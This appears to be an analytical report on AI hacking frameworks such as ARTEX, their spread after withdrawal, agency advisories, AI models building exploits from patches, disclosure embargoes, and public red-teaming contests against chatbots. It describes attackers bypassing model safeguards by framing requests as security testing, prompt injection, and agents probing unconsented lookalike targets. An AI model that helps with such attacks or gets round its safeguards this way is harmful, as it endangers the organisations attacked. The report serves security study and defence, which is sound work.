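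CrowdStrike linked a group it calls Vapor Panda to an October campaign that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal customers' access keys for paid AI models. They then used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys, so the victims paid for the next attacks.

In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) had the operator's leaked logs for one attack, an unusually good source that let them compare what the attacker's agents did with what the target recorded. They also report "explosive growth" in successful attacks of this kind. They work for Wiz, which sells cloud security, but several of its competitors and two US agencies have described the same trend.

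Some intruders using ARTEX gained administrator-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. The FBI gives no average, so these may be the fastest cases. ARTEX generates so much traffic that it often sets off alarms, but the agents may finish before anyone works out what the alarms mean.

The FBI finds ARTEX especially good at breaking into neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and applications for sales staff. The main reason may be that agents reduce the effort required. A skilled criminal wouldn't spend two days on a forgotten supplier portal that probably contains nothing useful, but an agent can examine hundreds with little effort, and only one has to be useful. Systems that were safe because nobody bothered to attack them therefore lose that protection, even if the agents use no new techniques.

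Ordinary defences still worked sometimes. The FBI reports that security software blocked AI agents trying to move to a network's central servers. It also reports that AI agents listed the machines that lacked one such product.

The FBI says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once. This would be the most damaging effect of publishing it. The claim is plausible given how the tool works, and Amazon's account of the FortiGate attackers supports a similar claim about AI tools in general. But the best-known cases involve state-backed hackers and organised thieves, who had other ways to break into systems. It is unknown how many of ARTEX's users are novices.

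### What happened after the withdrawal

On 8 October, after attackers had been using ARTEX for about two months, Autumn-27 removed it from GitHub. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) quotes the developer as saying that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent". The developer promised to make ARTEX closed-source and stop updating it.

Somebody put an English translation on GitHub the same day. By 24 November it had almost 18,500 stars, at least nine times the FBI's estimate for the original after ten weeks, and users had copied ("forked") it more than 6,900 times. Other people published renamed versions. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* describes how hackers used one of these, AntiFox, to steal cloud credentials. A paid version called ARTEX PRO also appeared. Cox spoke to several people who were still offering the tool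 to anyone who wanted it.

The best measure of the spread is a count of ARTEX control panels, or consoles, by the security company Intezer, reported in The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Anyone who runs ARTEX has to host a console on a server. Every version of the console shows the same icon in the browser tab, so researchers can find consoles by searching records of the public internet for that icon. Intezer found 8,427 consoles between 1 June and 24 November, of which 831 appeared before the withdrawal and 7,596 after it.

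The Hacker News gives weekly rates for August and for the period after the withdrawal. The totals give a rough rate for the weeks in between, assuming about 40 of the first 831 consoles had appeared by the end of August.

| Period in 2026 | New consoles per week |
|---|---|
| August | Fewer than 10 |
| 1 September to 8 October | About 145 |
| 8 October to 24 November | 900 to 1,300 |

The middle row shows that ARTEX was already spreading quickly before its developer withdrew it. The withdrawal may have attracted some curious people, but so did news of the attacks and later the FBI's alert. The English translation can't explain most of the increase, since 80% of the consoles whose language Intezer could read were in Chinese and 19% in English. The figures show that the withdrawal failed to stop the spread, but not that it made things worse. Nobody can tell whether the number would have been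 higher if the original had stayed up.

The total overstates the number of users. Intezer counted internet addresses, so an operator who moved to a new server was counted twice, and half of the consoles were reachable for eight days or less. But about 4,200 were online in the final week alone, around five times as many as had appeared in the whole period before the withdrawal. Double counting could hardly explain a difference that large.

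A bigger uncertainty is how many consoles belong to attackers. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports that the security company Censys found 1,465 servers with exposed consoles in early November. At least a tenth of the consoles researchers found then were running alongside other malicious tools, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. A tenth of the 4,200 consoles in the last week of Intezer's count would be 420. That is only a rough guide, because professional testers also keep such tools on their servers, and the count misses careful attackers who hide their consoles from the public internet.

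Some of the other consoles belong to people studying ARTEX. Joensen (2026), in *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, ran it against his own security company's website and tricked it into attacking itself. *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two teams that found ways for a target to run code in the part of the tool that holds the operator's credentials. Defenders could examine ARTEX this closely because anyone could run it. This is a benefit of publication, although they needed to examine ARTEX only because attackers had it too.

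Joensen also noticed that ARTEX quickly started considering companies that only looked like its target. Even if users were vetted, an honest tester who gave it a broad instruction could therefore attack a business that never agreed to a test.

Like ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI was withdrawn in November by the Chinese security company ThreatBook. At the end of the month, CISA still listed it among the tools attackers used. It is too early to say whether the withdrawal has reduced its use, but existing copies still work. Withdrawal might be more effective if it happened before attackers noticed a tool, or if the sites hosting copies also removed them. GitHub took down the ProxyLogon exploit in 2021, but users were still forking the English version of ARTEX there in late November.

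### What US agencies asked defenders to do

Private companies gave the first detailed advice. On 30 October, two weeks before the FBI's alert, Google published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which included guidance on resisting ARTEX and similar tools. CISA followed on 30 November, saying it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

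CISA asked organisations to do the following:

- put fewer systems on the internet
- install updates promptly, starting with the most dangerous flaws
- use login methods that resist phishing, and give each account only the access it needs
- divide networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest
- store activity logs where an intruder can't alter them, and watch for sudden bursts of activity
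- rehearse their response, and decide in advance who may cut off a compromised system

Hardly any of this is specific to AI. The British cybersecurity agency titled its alert "Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster". If organisations had followed the standard advice, ARTEX would have found much less to attack. But they have neglected that advice for years, and may not start following it just because a new tool makes neglect more dangerous.

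On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The agencies write "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order. The FBI now treats ARTEX as one example of a general shift towards automated attacks, and some of its advice responds to their speed. It recommends that systems automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards, because a team that needs four hours to approve a shutdown can't stop a three-hour intrusion. It also recommends that organisations replace permanent machine passwords with ones that expire quickly and permit only one task.

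The FBI also recommends automated testing of an organisation's own network, because occasional tests by people measure only how well the network resists attackers working at human speed. This gives some support to the developers of testing frameworks, who say their tools are meant to find weaknesses before attackers do. But an organisation could buy the testing from a vetted company, so the recommendation doesn't settle whether such tools should be free to everyone.

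A list of technical warning signs is less useful against ARTEX than against ordinary malware. ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so it leaves no copy on the victim's machine. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 versions operators had built from 11 forks and found that agents replaced blocked internet addresses within minutes. The FBI published a long list of addresses on 5 December but warned that innocent people may now be using them.

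Neither CISA nor the FBI has said how large the problem is. CISA declined to say how many federal agencies attackers had breached in this way (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The FBI's December notice identified no victims or culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Switzerland, by contrast, has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents. People were also quick to blame ARTEX for outages that hit Microsoft, US air traffic and several banks in mid-November, but there was no evidence connecting them to it (Stanton, 2026, *What is ARTEX?*).

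These advisories are official action of the weaker kind, and the agencies were responding to break-ins, not to a demonstration.

### What the framework added and what the models supplied

Because ARTEX needs an outside model, its developer and the models' makers share responsibility for what it can do. The model interprets the goal, identifies weak points in the output and writes the commands. ARTEX runs those commands, records what the agents find and lets many agents work at once.

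ARTEX works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the attackers whose consoles investigators examined mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, their low price and their lack of visible safeguards when a request looks like penetration testing. Model makers seem limited in what they can do about such requests, because authorised testers and criminals send much the same ones. To keep its honest security customers, a maker has to accept these requests and find the criminals in some other way.

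Better models can make a framework much more dangerous without any change to its code, as happened with Happe and Cito's agent Cochise. ARTEX came out about a year after Villager and HexStrike, so it could use better models from the start. That may explain why attackers did so much more with it than anyone has shown they did with the two older tools in 2025.

But better models don't explain why ARTEX overtook its rivals, because PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI and the others could use the same models in the autumn of 2026. Intezer still found far more consoles for ARTEX than for any of them, although it probably undercounted PentAGI and another framework, Cairn, which were online before its data began. Something about ARTEX itself, perhaps its ease of use or its fame, must account for the lead. This lead is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because many ARTEX operators might otherwise have chosen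 PentAGI.

Anthropic also expects the software around a model to distinguish the most dangerous attackers. Its evidence is an espionage campaign it disrupted in 2025. The attackers used about as many techniques as groups Anthropic rates as medium risk, but they had an AI agent carry out the stages of the attack in sequence, and Anthropic gave the campaign its highest risk score. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes the campaign as apparently the first publicly known case of AI carrying out such attacks on well-defended targets by itself. The campaign took place at least eight months before ARTEX was released, so a capable group didn't need a published framework.

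An invented example shows why nobody can simply divide the blame between ARTEX and the language model. Suppose a novice manages 2 break-ins a month with only the model, none with only ARTEX, and 20 with both. Taking away ARTEX would prevent 18 break-ins, and taking away the model would prevent all 20. These add up to 38, although only 20 break-ins happen, because 18 of them need both and are counted twice.

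The figure for ARTEX also depends on which other frameworks are available. If the same novice could manage 15 break-ins with PentAGI, removing ARTEX would prevent only 5. Each developer could then say that withholding one framework changes little, even though releasing all of them would account for the full 18. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to ask what the whole field should do avoids this problem, but it doesn't help a developer whose rivals have already published.

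Real numbers for this calculation would have to come from an experiment. Researchers could give novices the same model and practice network, assign each of them ARTEX, another framework or only a chat window, and count how many in each group got in. Investigators have concentrated on the number of intrusions with ARTEX, which can't show what its users would have done without it.

### The prototypes nobody hears about

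All of these tools became well known because somebody used them in an attack, or appeared to, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often a published tool leads to harm. A fair estimate would divide the number of tools that attackers adopted by the number published, but only the first number gets any attention.

The figure missing for AI hacking tools can be estimated for ordinary exploits. Kenna Security's figures imply that about one in five flaws with public exploit code had recorded attacks, against about 2.6% of flaws without it. Whatever explains the difference, about four out of five flaws with public exploit code had no recorded attacks.

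There is no comparable figure for AI hacking tools. CISA names five frameworks that attackers have used, but the misuse rate depends on how many such tools developers have published. It would be 20% if they had published 25 and 1% if they had published 500. Happe and Cito's audit counted 21 papers with released code but did not count misuse of that code. Most published prototypes have no recorded misuse, but unless somebody has looked for misuse, the lack of records is not good evidence that none occurred.

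Even if none of the 21 releases were misused, that wouldn't show that publishing is safe, because a sample this small can rule out only fairly high rates of misuse. If each release had a 13% chance of being misused, independently of the others, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them would be.

The number of tools that attackers have used is uncertain too. An agent on an attacker's server may leave nothing that identifies the framework, and the victim may record only a stolen password and a burst of traffic. Investigators are also more likely to recognise ARTEX than an obscure university prototype. Missed uses make publication look safer than it is, while the attention to notorious cases makes it look more dangerous, and nobody knows which error is larger.

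Published tools could also cause a great deal of harm even if few are misused. Suppose only one of 100 published tools ever helped an attacker, and that tool was ARTEX. The thefts from South Korean financial institutions alone exposed about 67,000 people, an average of 670 for each of the 100 tools. A developer who looked at a typical release would expect no victims.

Developers may be able to tell before release which tools are more dangerous. ARTEX came ready to run, with a control panel in the browser and support for cheap models that rarely refused requests. An academic prototype that works only on its authors' practice network and takes a specialist a week to set up is much less useful to a criminal. With so few well-documented cases, this is more a reasonable guess than a finding. It also applies only to the tool as first released, since someone else can add a control panel later and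 a better model can make up for a user's lack of skill.

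## Whether attackers could now build the same attack themselves

A third position is that publishing an exploit matters less than either side assumes, because an attacker with a good AI model may be able to write one from a patch, an advisory or even a rough description. If so, publication gives attackers little that they couldn't soon make themselves, but keeping a flaw secret also protects people for less time than it used to.

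### What a patch gives away

A patch has to change the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the flaw was, and often what it was. For example, a reader who sees the new size limit in libssh2 can tell that earlier versions had none. Security specialists call the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines the *patch gap*.

Open-source projects often have a longer gap, because they may publish the repaired source code well before they release the repaired program. Mozilla does this with its Firefox browser. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements until the release. This hides the fixes only if attackers can't examine every change.

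Examining the changes in a patch used to take scarce skill and a lot of time. In the Anthropic study *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note that the WannaCry worm of 2017 appeared 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 patched flaws, so a company that installed updates within a month was ahead of attackers on most of those flaws.

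An early sign of change came in a 2024 experiment, in which an agent running GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given the official description of each, but only 7% without it. Other models and commercial scanning programs exploited none, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). GPT-4 is now far out of date, so the 7% result doesn't show what current models can find unaided.

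### The cohttp case

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, helps maintain software for the programming language OCaml. His *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) describes what happened in August when he repaired cohttp, an OCaml library that handles web traffic. The flaw let a visitor use a specially written web address to reach files outside a site's shared folder. The finder had used Anthropic's model Fable, and the report reached Madhavapeddy privately through the trading firm Jane Street.

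Before studying the flaw in detail, he asked an AI agent to look for problems in how the affected code handled file paths. Fable refused because its safeguards block such work for people outside Anthropic's restricted programme. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, found several related problems. His agent then wrote an exploit for a local test server in under a minute.

After discussing possible fixes with the person who reported the flaw, Madhavapeddy posted one as a public proposal so that more people could check it. Checking normally takes a few days, and he would have considered a release within a week or two reasonable. About ten minutes after he posted the fix, his own website was receiving requests that tried to exploit the flaw. He concluded that automated programs watch public code for security fixes and then look for sites to attack.

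Scanners constantly try tricks of this kind on websites, so without a count from ordinary days, we can't tell from one site's logs whether the proposed fix prompted these requests, even though the timing is striking. The requests also came after Madhavapeddy had made the fix public. If he is right about the cause, they show the danger of repairing a flaw in the open, not a failure of private reporting.

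His experiment with the agents is the greater threat to secrecy, because he could have run it before any fix was public. But his hint pointed to the right code and the right kind of mistake, which is more than most rumours would supply.

Madhavapeddy also cites two cases with real attackers. The first attempts to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, came nine hours after the advisory, when no public exploit existed. The attackers must have worked out their own attack, though not necessarily with AI. For a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, the first attempts came 20 hours after the advisory.

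Bruce Schneier, who has long defended publishing exploits, drew attention to the cohttp case in September. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison as saying that discovery at this speed appears incompatible with how open-source projects use embargoes.

### What an exploit costs to build

Controlled tests give a better idea of what attackers can build. Xiao and colleagues gave Anthropic's models, which had no internet access, recent fixes for Firefox and Windows. The best model, Mythos Preview, built its first Firefox exploit within an hour and eight in about 12 hours. These worked against the browser's JavaScript engine running by itself, so an attacker would still have had to get past Firefox's other protections. The Windows exploits gave an ordinary account complete control of the machine, which helps only an intruder who already has an account.

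Mythos Preview was not open to the public, so a test with an open-weight model is better evidence of what ordinary criminals could do. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was given only what was public on the day of each Firefox release. It had to pick out the security fixes itself and had up to 48 hours for each version. It built web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

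*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more modest step on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agent received a patch and had to crash the unpatched kernel. A crash shows that the agent has found the flaw and can trigger it, but turning a crash into control of the machine is usually much harder.

The lowest cost figures come from Anyday Security, the company that offers exploits to verified defenders. In November 2026 it reported a median cost of $25.42 for exploits that GLM-5.3 built from advisories and patches.

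| Test | Starting point | What counted as success | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, Linux | The patch | A crash | 56 of 100 flaws | About $4 per attempt |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | The patch and a severity rating | Running code through the JavaScript engine | 8 of 18 patches | Not stated |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | The update and the advisory | Complete control from an ordinary account | 8 exploits from 21 patches | About $2,000 per exploit |
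| Ament and colleagues, Firefox | Everything public on release day | A web page that steals a file | 6 of 6 versions | About $1,000 per version, after set-up |
| Anyday Security, browsers and operating systems | The patch and the advisory | At least a crash | More than 200 flaws, out of "hundreds" | Median of $25.42 |

Anyday Security has a product to sell, and its count of more than 200 includes flaws that the model used only to cause a crash. Pu and colleagues' figure makes such a low price believable for crashes, but the research figures for complete attacks are 40 to 80 times higher. The company does describe one run, costing $48.65, that took control of a Linux machine. The price may therefore be falling quickly, but an independent team would have to repeat the result across many flaws to confirm this.

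The $1,000 figure from Epoch AI's test also excludes most of the spending. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, or over $16,000 for each of the six versions. Some of that paid for a realistic offline copy of the browser's surroundings, which a criminal might not need. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Ament and colleagues reported to Mozilla and Mozilla patched on 27 October. A similar effort against Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

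Simple flaws cost much less to exploit. A system that examines Node.js packages, small building blocks for web software, cost about eight cents to run for each package it exploited, according to *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026).

Restricting the best models delays all this by about half a year. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards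 in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues met no refusals after describing their work as a security exercise.

### Attack and repair compared

Cheap exploits would matter less if the same models helped software makers repair flaws just as quickly. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) compared the two tasks in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, using three AI systems and 209 publicly known memory flaws. For each flaw, every system tried both to trigger it and to repair it, starting from the same crash report.

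| System | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 percentage points |
| Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 percentage points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 percentage points |

The small advantage for repair in the last row could be due to chance. Even the weakest attacker succeeded on 77% of the flaws, which supports the claim that people can get exploits for known flaws even when none are published. Results varied greatly with the type of flaw. On 20 flaws in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, Opus 4.7 exploited all of them but repaired only 11.

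Heldt and colleagues then tested seven systems on five programs whose flaws had no public advisory or fix. The systems scored higher on repair than on attack for two programs and lower for the other three. The widest gap was 0.60 for attack against 0.08 for repair, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attack and repair had different marking schemes, so these gaps don't measure how far ahead attackers are in practice. The researchers also chose programs they knew well, and five programs can't represent software in general.

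A repair that passes its first test may still leave a way in. In 92 of 524 periods of testing, or about 18%, another exploit worked after the original one had stopped. Some of those periods covered half-finished repairs. In a separate contest, an attacking agent could read each patch and try again. It won 115 of 117 rounds, but it also won if the patch broke the program, and the researchers checked only five rounds in detail.

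The agents judged their own repairs poorly. Of the 12 repairs to nonpublic flaws that the agents declared complete and the researchers scored, nine fell short of full marks. A maintainer who rushes out an AI-written patch because it stops the reported attack could easily have to patch again while attackers examine the same code.

### Who still gains from a published exploit

For a skilled group that already reads patches, a published exploit saves perhaps a day or two and a few thousand dollars. Someone who doesn't know how to set up an agent, or doesn't want to, gains much more. Ament and colleagues designed their test to imitate an unsophisticated attacker, but the people running it were researchers with a large budget. None of these studies measured how many novices could produce a working exploit with a model.

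Publishing an exploit helps attackers less if novices can already build it themselves, as an invented example shows. Suppose a maker releases a patch, and users install it ten days later. Ten skilled groups can each build an exploit in two days, while 500 novices will attack only if somebody gives them one. Publishing an exploit with the patch gives each skilled group two extra days and each novice ten, which adds 5,020 attacker-days. If better models let 400 of the novices build their own exploit in two days, publication adds two days for each of 410 attackers and ten for each of the remaining 100. The total falls by nearly two thirds, to 1,820, but even without publication 410 attackers now have an exploit, up from ten.

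The calculation also applies only if a patch exists. Many of the flaws in Exploitarium had no patch to read, so an attacker would have had to find them independently.

Models can find some unpublished flaws themselves. GLM-5.3 supplied the unpublished flaw that its later Firefox attacks needed, and Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software with Mythos Preview. Average attack scores on Heldt and colleagues' nonpublic programs ranged from 0.19 to 0.60. But finding any flaw in a large program is easier than finding the particular one a researcher is withholding, and nobody has measured well how often models find the withheld one.

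Hints didn't always help either. When Heldt and colleagues told agents running GPT-6 Sol where in the code to look, the attack score rose in one of seven comparisons and fell in two. The test was very small, but it is a reason not to treat cohttp as typical.

The argument is weakest for complete tools. An exploit for one version of Firefox stops working once people update, but the system that built it can be used to attack the next version. Publishing Epoch AI's whole set-up would have saved an attacker much of the $100,000, while publishing one of its exploits would have saved about $1,000. Xiao and colleagues also point out that building an exploit is only one step in a real attack. Somebody still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and a framework such as ARTEX takes over this work. The people who adopted ARTEX had access to the same models as everyone else and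 could perhaps have built something similar, but they evidently preferred to copy it.

### What an embargo still buys

During an embargo, only the finder and the maker know about the flaw, so a model has no patch to read. The results for Firefox, Windows and Linux therefore concern the time after a fix becomes public, and they don't directly show that embargoes have stopped working. An embargo fails before the fix is public only if somebody leaks a hint or finds the same flaw independently.

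Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines because, it says, more flaws are being independently rediscovered as models improve, though it gives no figures. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time makers get to fix a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45.

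Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that somebody else finds a given flaw. Over a three-month embargo, the chance that somebody else finds it is about 6%. If better models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance rises to 49%, and cutting the embargo to one month would lower that to 20%.

But a shorter deadline helps only if the maker works faster. If the maker still needs two months, an unpublished flaw has a 64% chance of staying secret until the patch is ready, while publishing after one month exposes every user for the second month. Anthropic tries to deal with this by including a suggested patch where it can and by agreeing to longer timetables for critical infrastructure and other software that is slow to update. The new targets will probably be hard to meet, because some serious flaws Anthropic had reported were already past the old 90-day deadline when it announced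 the policy. It gave their maintainers another 30 days.

Some open-source developers have decided that secrecy is too much of a burden. The cURL project now sends reports of low and medium severity directly to its public bug list, and *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) encourages others to do the same. Maintainers working under an embargo can't use their public testing systems or ask volunteers to review a fix, and they have to remember who knows about which flaw. Bressers says a team at a large company can barely manage this, and an unpaid developer with a hundred reports a month can't. He admits that a critical flaw left in public for months might help criminals, and calls his predictions speculation. cURL doesn't send serious flaws to the public list, which avoids the worst of that risk if someone rates their severity correctly. Microsoft rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in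 Xiao and colleagues' test as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them.

Red Hat, which sells and supports Linux software, still defends coordinated disclosure. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process that depends on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the case in more detail. Specialists still have to confirm that a flaw is real, judge how serious it is, write a reliable fix and tell the people running the software what to do. A model that finds flaws faster creates more of this work. Heldt and colleagues' results on failed repairs support this. Red Hat also benefits from embargoes, because it hears about flaws early and can prepare fixes for its customers.

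Even a very short embargo can be useful. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit*, describes how the security company Semgrep used less than a day's notice of a serious flaw to add protections to its product and draft warnings to customers. Another company then published about six hours early, before the maker had released its patch. An embargo this short depends only on a few companies keeping their word, so it can work even if the flaw wouldn't have stayed hidden for months.

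That may get harder as more companies have to be told. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more disclosures involving several organisations at once, because people using AI are examining the same widely shared code.

### Releasing fixes faster

If attackers can work out a flaw from its fix within hours, software makers have good reason to shorten the patch gap, whatever they think about publishing exploits. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the main release more quickly, and separately publishing fixes for flaws that an attacker could combine. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which is still slow compared with GLM-5.3's fastest time of 12 hours.

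According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy's proposals include developing fixes in private, releasing software continuously and *virtual patching*. A virtual patch is a filter in front of a server that blocks an attack while the program behind it still contains the flaw. It can protect owners who can't update at once, though a filter that matches only one version of an attack may miss the next.

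Private development conflicts with Madhavapeddy's reason for publishing his fix, which was to have more people check it. A browser company can pay its own engineers to check fixes. A volunteer project may have to choose between a fix that few people have reviewed and one that attackers can read before users install it.

Users also don't necessarily get a fix sooner when the original developers work faster. Google can update Chrome on people's machines directly, but OCaml's developers don't control the computers that run their software. Pu and colleagues note that Linux fixes often take dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year, to reach the versions people use, such as Ubuntu and Android. Even in a well-managed group of Windows machines, Xiao and colleagues expect a forced restart only on the eleventh day. Medical devices and industrial controllers may have to wait for a scheduled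 shutdown. For those, Xiao and colleagues put more hope in preventing flaws, for example by rewriting important components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors.

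## What public tests of AI models led their makers to fix

Whether anyone can repair a weakness in an AI system depends on where the weakness lies.

A company that runs a model on its own servers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, can change the product overnight for every user. Users don't have to install anything, so there is almost no patch gap. But the change may block only the reported attack. In *prompt injection*, for example, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system reads, such as an email, so that the system follows them instead of the user's. The company can block one such message within hours, but the model may still fail to distinguish an attacker's instructions from its user's.

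Open-weight models are harder to repair because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. To get the fix, each person running a copy has to switch to a better version or put a filter in front of the old one, and somebody who wants harmful output will do neither.

Weaknesses in people, such as trust in a familiar voice, are even harder to fix. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) reports that OpenAI delayed the public release of a voice-cloning tool in spring 2024 for safety reasons. The delay kept that tool from fraudsters but didn't make people any less likely to trust a voice they recognise.

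By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, publishing an attack should do the most good where a good defence exists, which suggests it helps most with hosted products. Most of the models in the big public tests were hosted.

### The 2023 test at DEF CON

The first large test took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In the White House post *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) calls it the first public event of its kind. ("Red-teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the event, and AI companies supplied eight language models.

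Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. The participants included 220 students SeedAI had flown in from 18 states. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for judging, and the judges accepted 2,702 as successful, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. That is 42% of submissions, although the slides give 45.39%.

Many of these successes were model errors rather than security breaches. The most popular of the 21 challenges was getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, and the second most popular was getting it to do a sum wrong. An attacker gains little from a wrong sum, so not all of the 2,702 accepted conversations exposed a flaw that needed patching.

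The organisers published their report in early April 2024, almost eight months after the event. According to DailyAI, they had planned to publish in February, which would have given the companies some time to try to fix the flaws. The companies also received the report in advance, so they had much longer than the 90 days that software makers usually get.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the challenge's report. The organisers found that the most successful attempts were hard to tell from ordinary chatbot use. A filter strict enough to stop them would therefore probably stop many honest users too. People could also unintentionally steer a model towards the answer they wanted. When users were aggressive, the models mostly matched their tone without making it worse, and in a few cases calmed things down.

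The published conversations didn't identify which company's model had produced each answer. Some companies had also supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied systems with extra layers of protection. Readers therefore couldn't tell which company had a problem, or check later whether it had solved it. Anonymity may have been necessary to get the companies to take part, but it removed the pressure that Schneier thinks makes publication work, because a flaw that nobody can trace to a company is unlikely to embarrass it.

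No company seems to have documented a change it made because of the event. Companies may have used the data without saying so, since the organisers offered it as a benchmark for testing models. But DEF CON concluded in its Hackers' Almanack, a review of the 2024 conference, that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure".

The same review describes a contest in which a team from Georgia Tech used AI to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed it in less than a week. They had a particular piece of code to correct, whereas a model's bad answer may come from billions of parameters that nobody can read the way they read code.

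DEF CON tried a different format in 2024, with nearly 500 participants. Model makers gave them feedback on their reports, and the organisers paid 48 people a total of $7,850. Sven Cattell, who ran both events, wrote afterwards that he would settle for making any break "expensive and short lived", since AI security can't aim to make a system unbreakable. Judging progress that way requires measuring how often attacks succeed, which later competitions did on a much larger scale.

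### Competitions with millions of attempts

The security company Gray Swan ran its largest test from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by revealing private information, in 44 simulated situations. Britain's AI Security Institute was the main sponsor and shared the judging with its American counterpart. Software first judged each entry, and people at the British institute heard appeals.

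A later Gray Swan competition tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reported the results.

| | DEF CON, 2023 | Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Gray Swan, results of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 8 | 22 | 13 |
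| Attempts | 17,469 conversations | 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | 2,702 | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate, from most to least resistant model | No figures by company | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| What the companies received | The report in advance | All the data, for sponsors | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones |

Gray Swan (2025) published the first figures from the spring competition on 9 May, about a month after it ended. Participants had broken every model many times on every type of task. Seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous at their makers' request. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) published the full paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, in July. They found that more capable models weren't reliably harder to break, so makers can't count on general progress to make their models secure.

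An attacker can try many times, so even these low success rates can leave a substantial chance that at least one attempt works. In spring 2025, 1.47% of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance, 100 attempts would have a 77% chance of producing at least one success. At 0.5%, the lowest rate in the later competition, the chance would be 39%.

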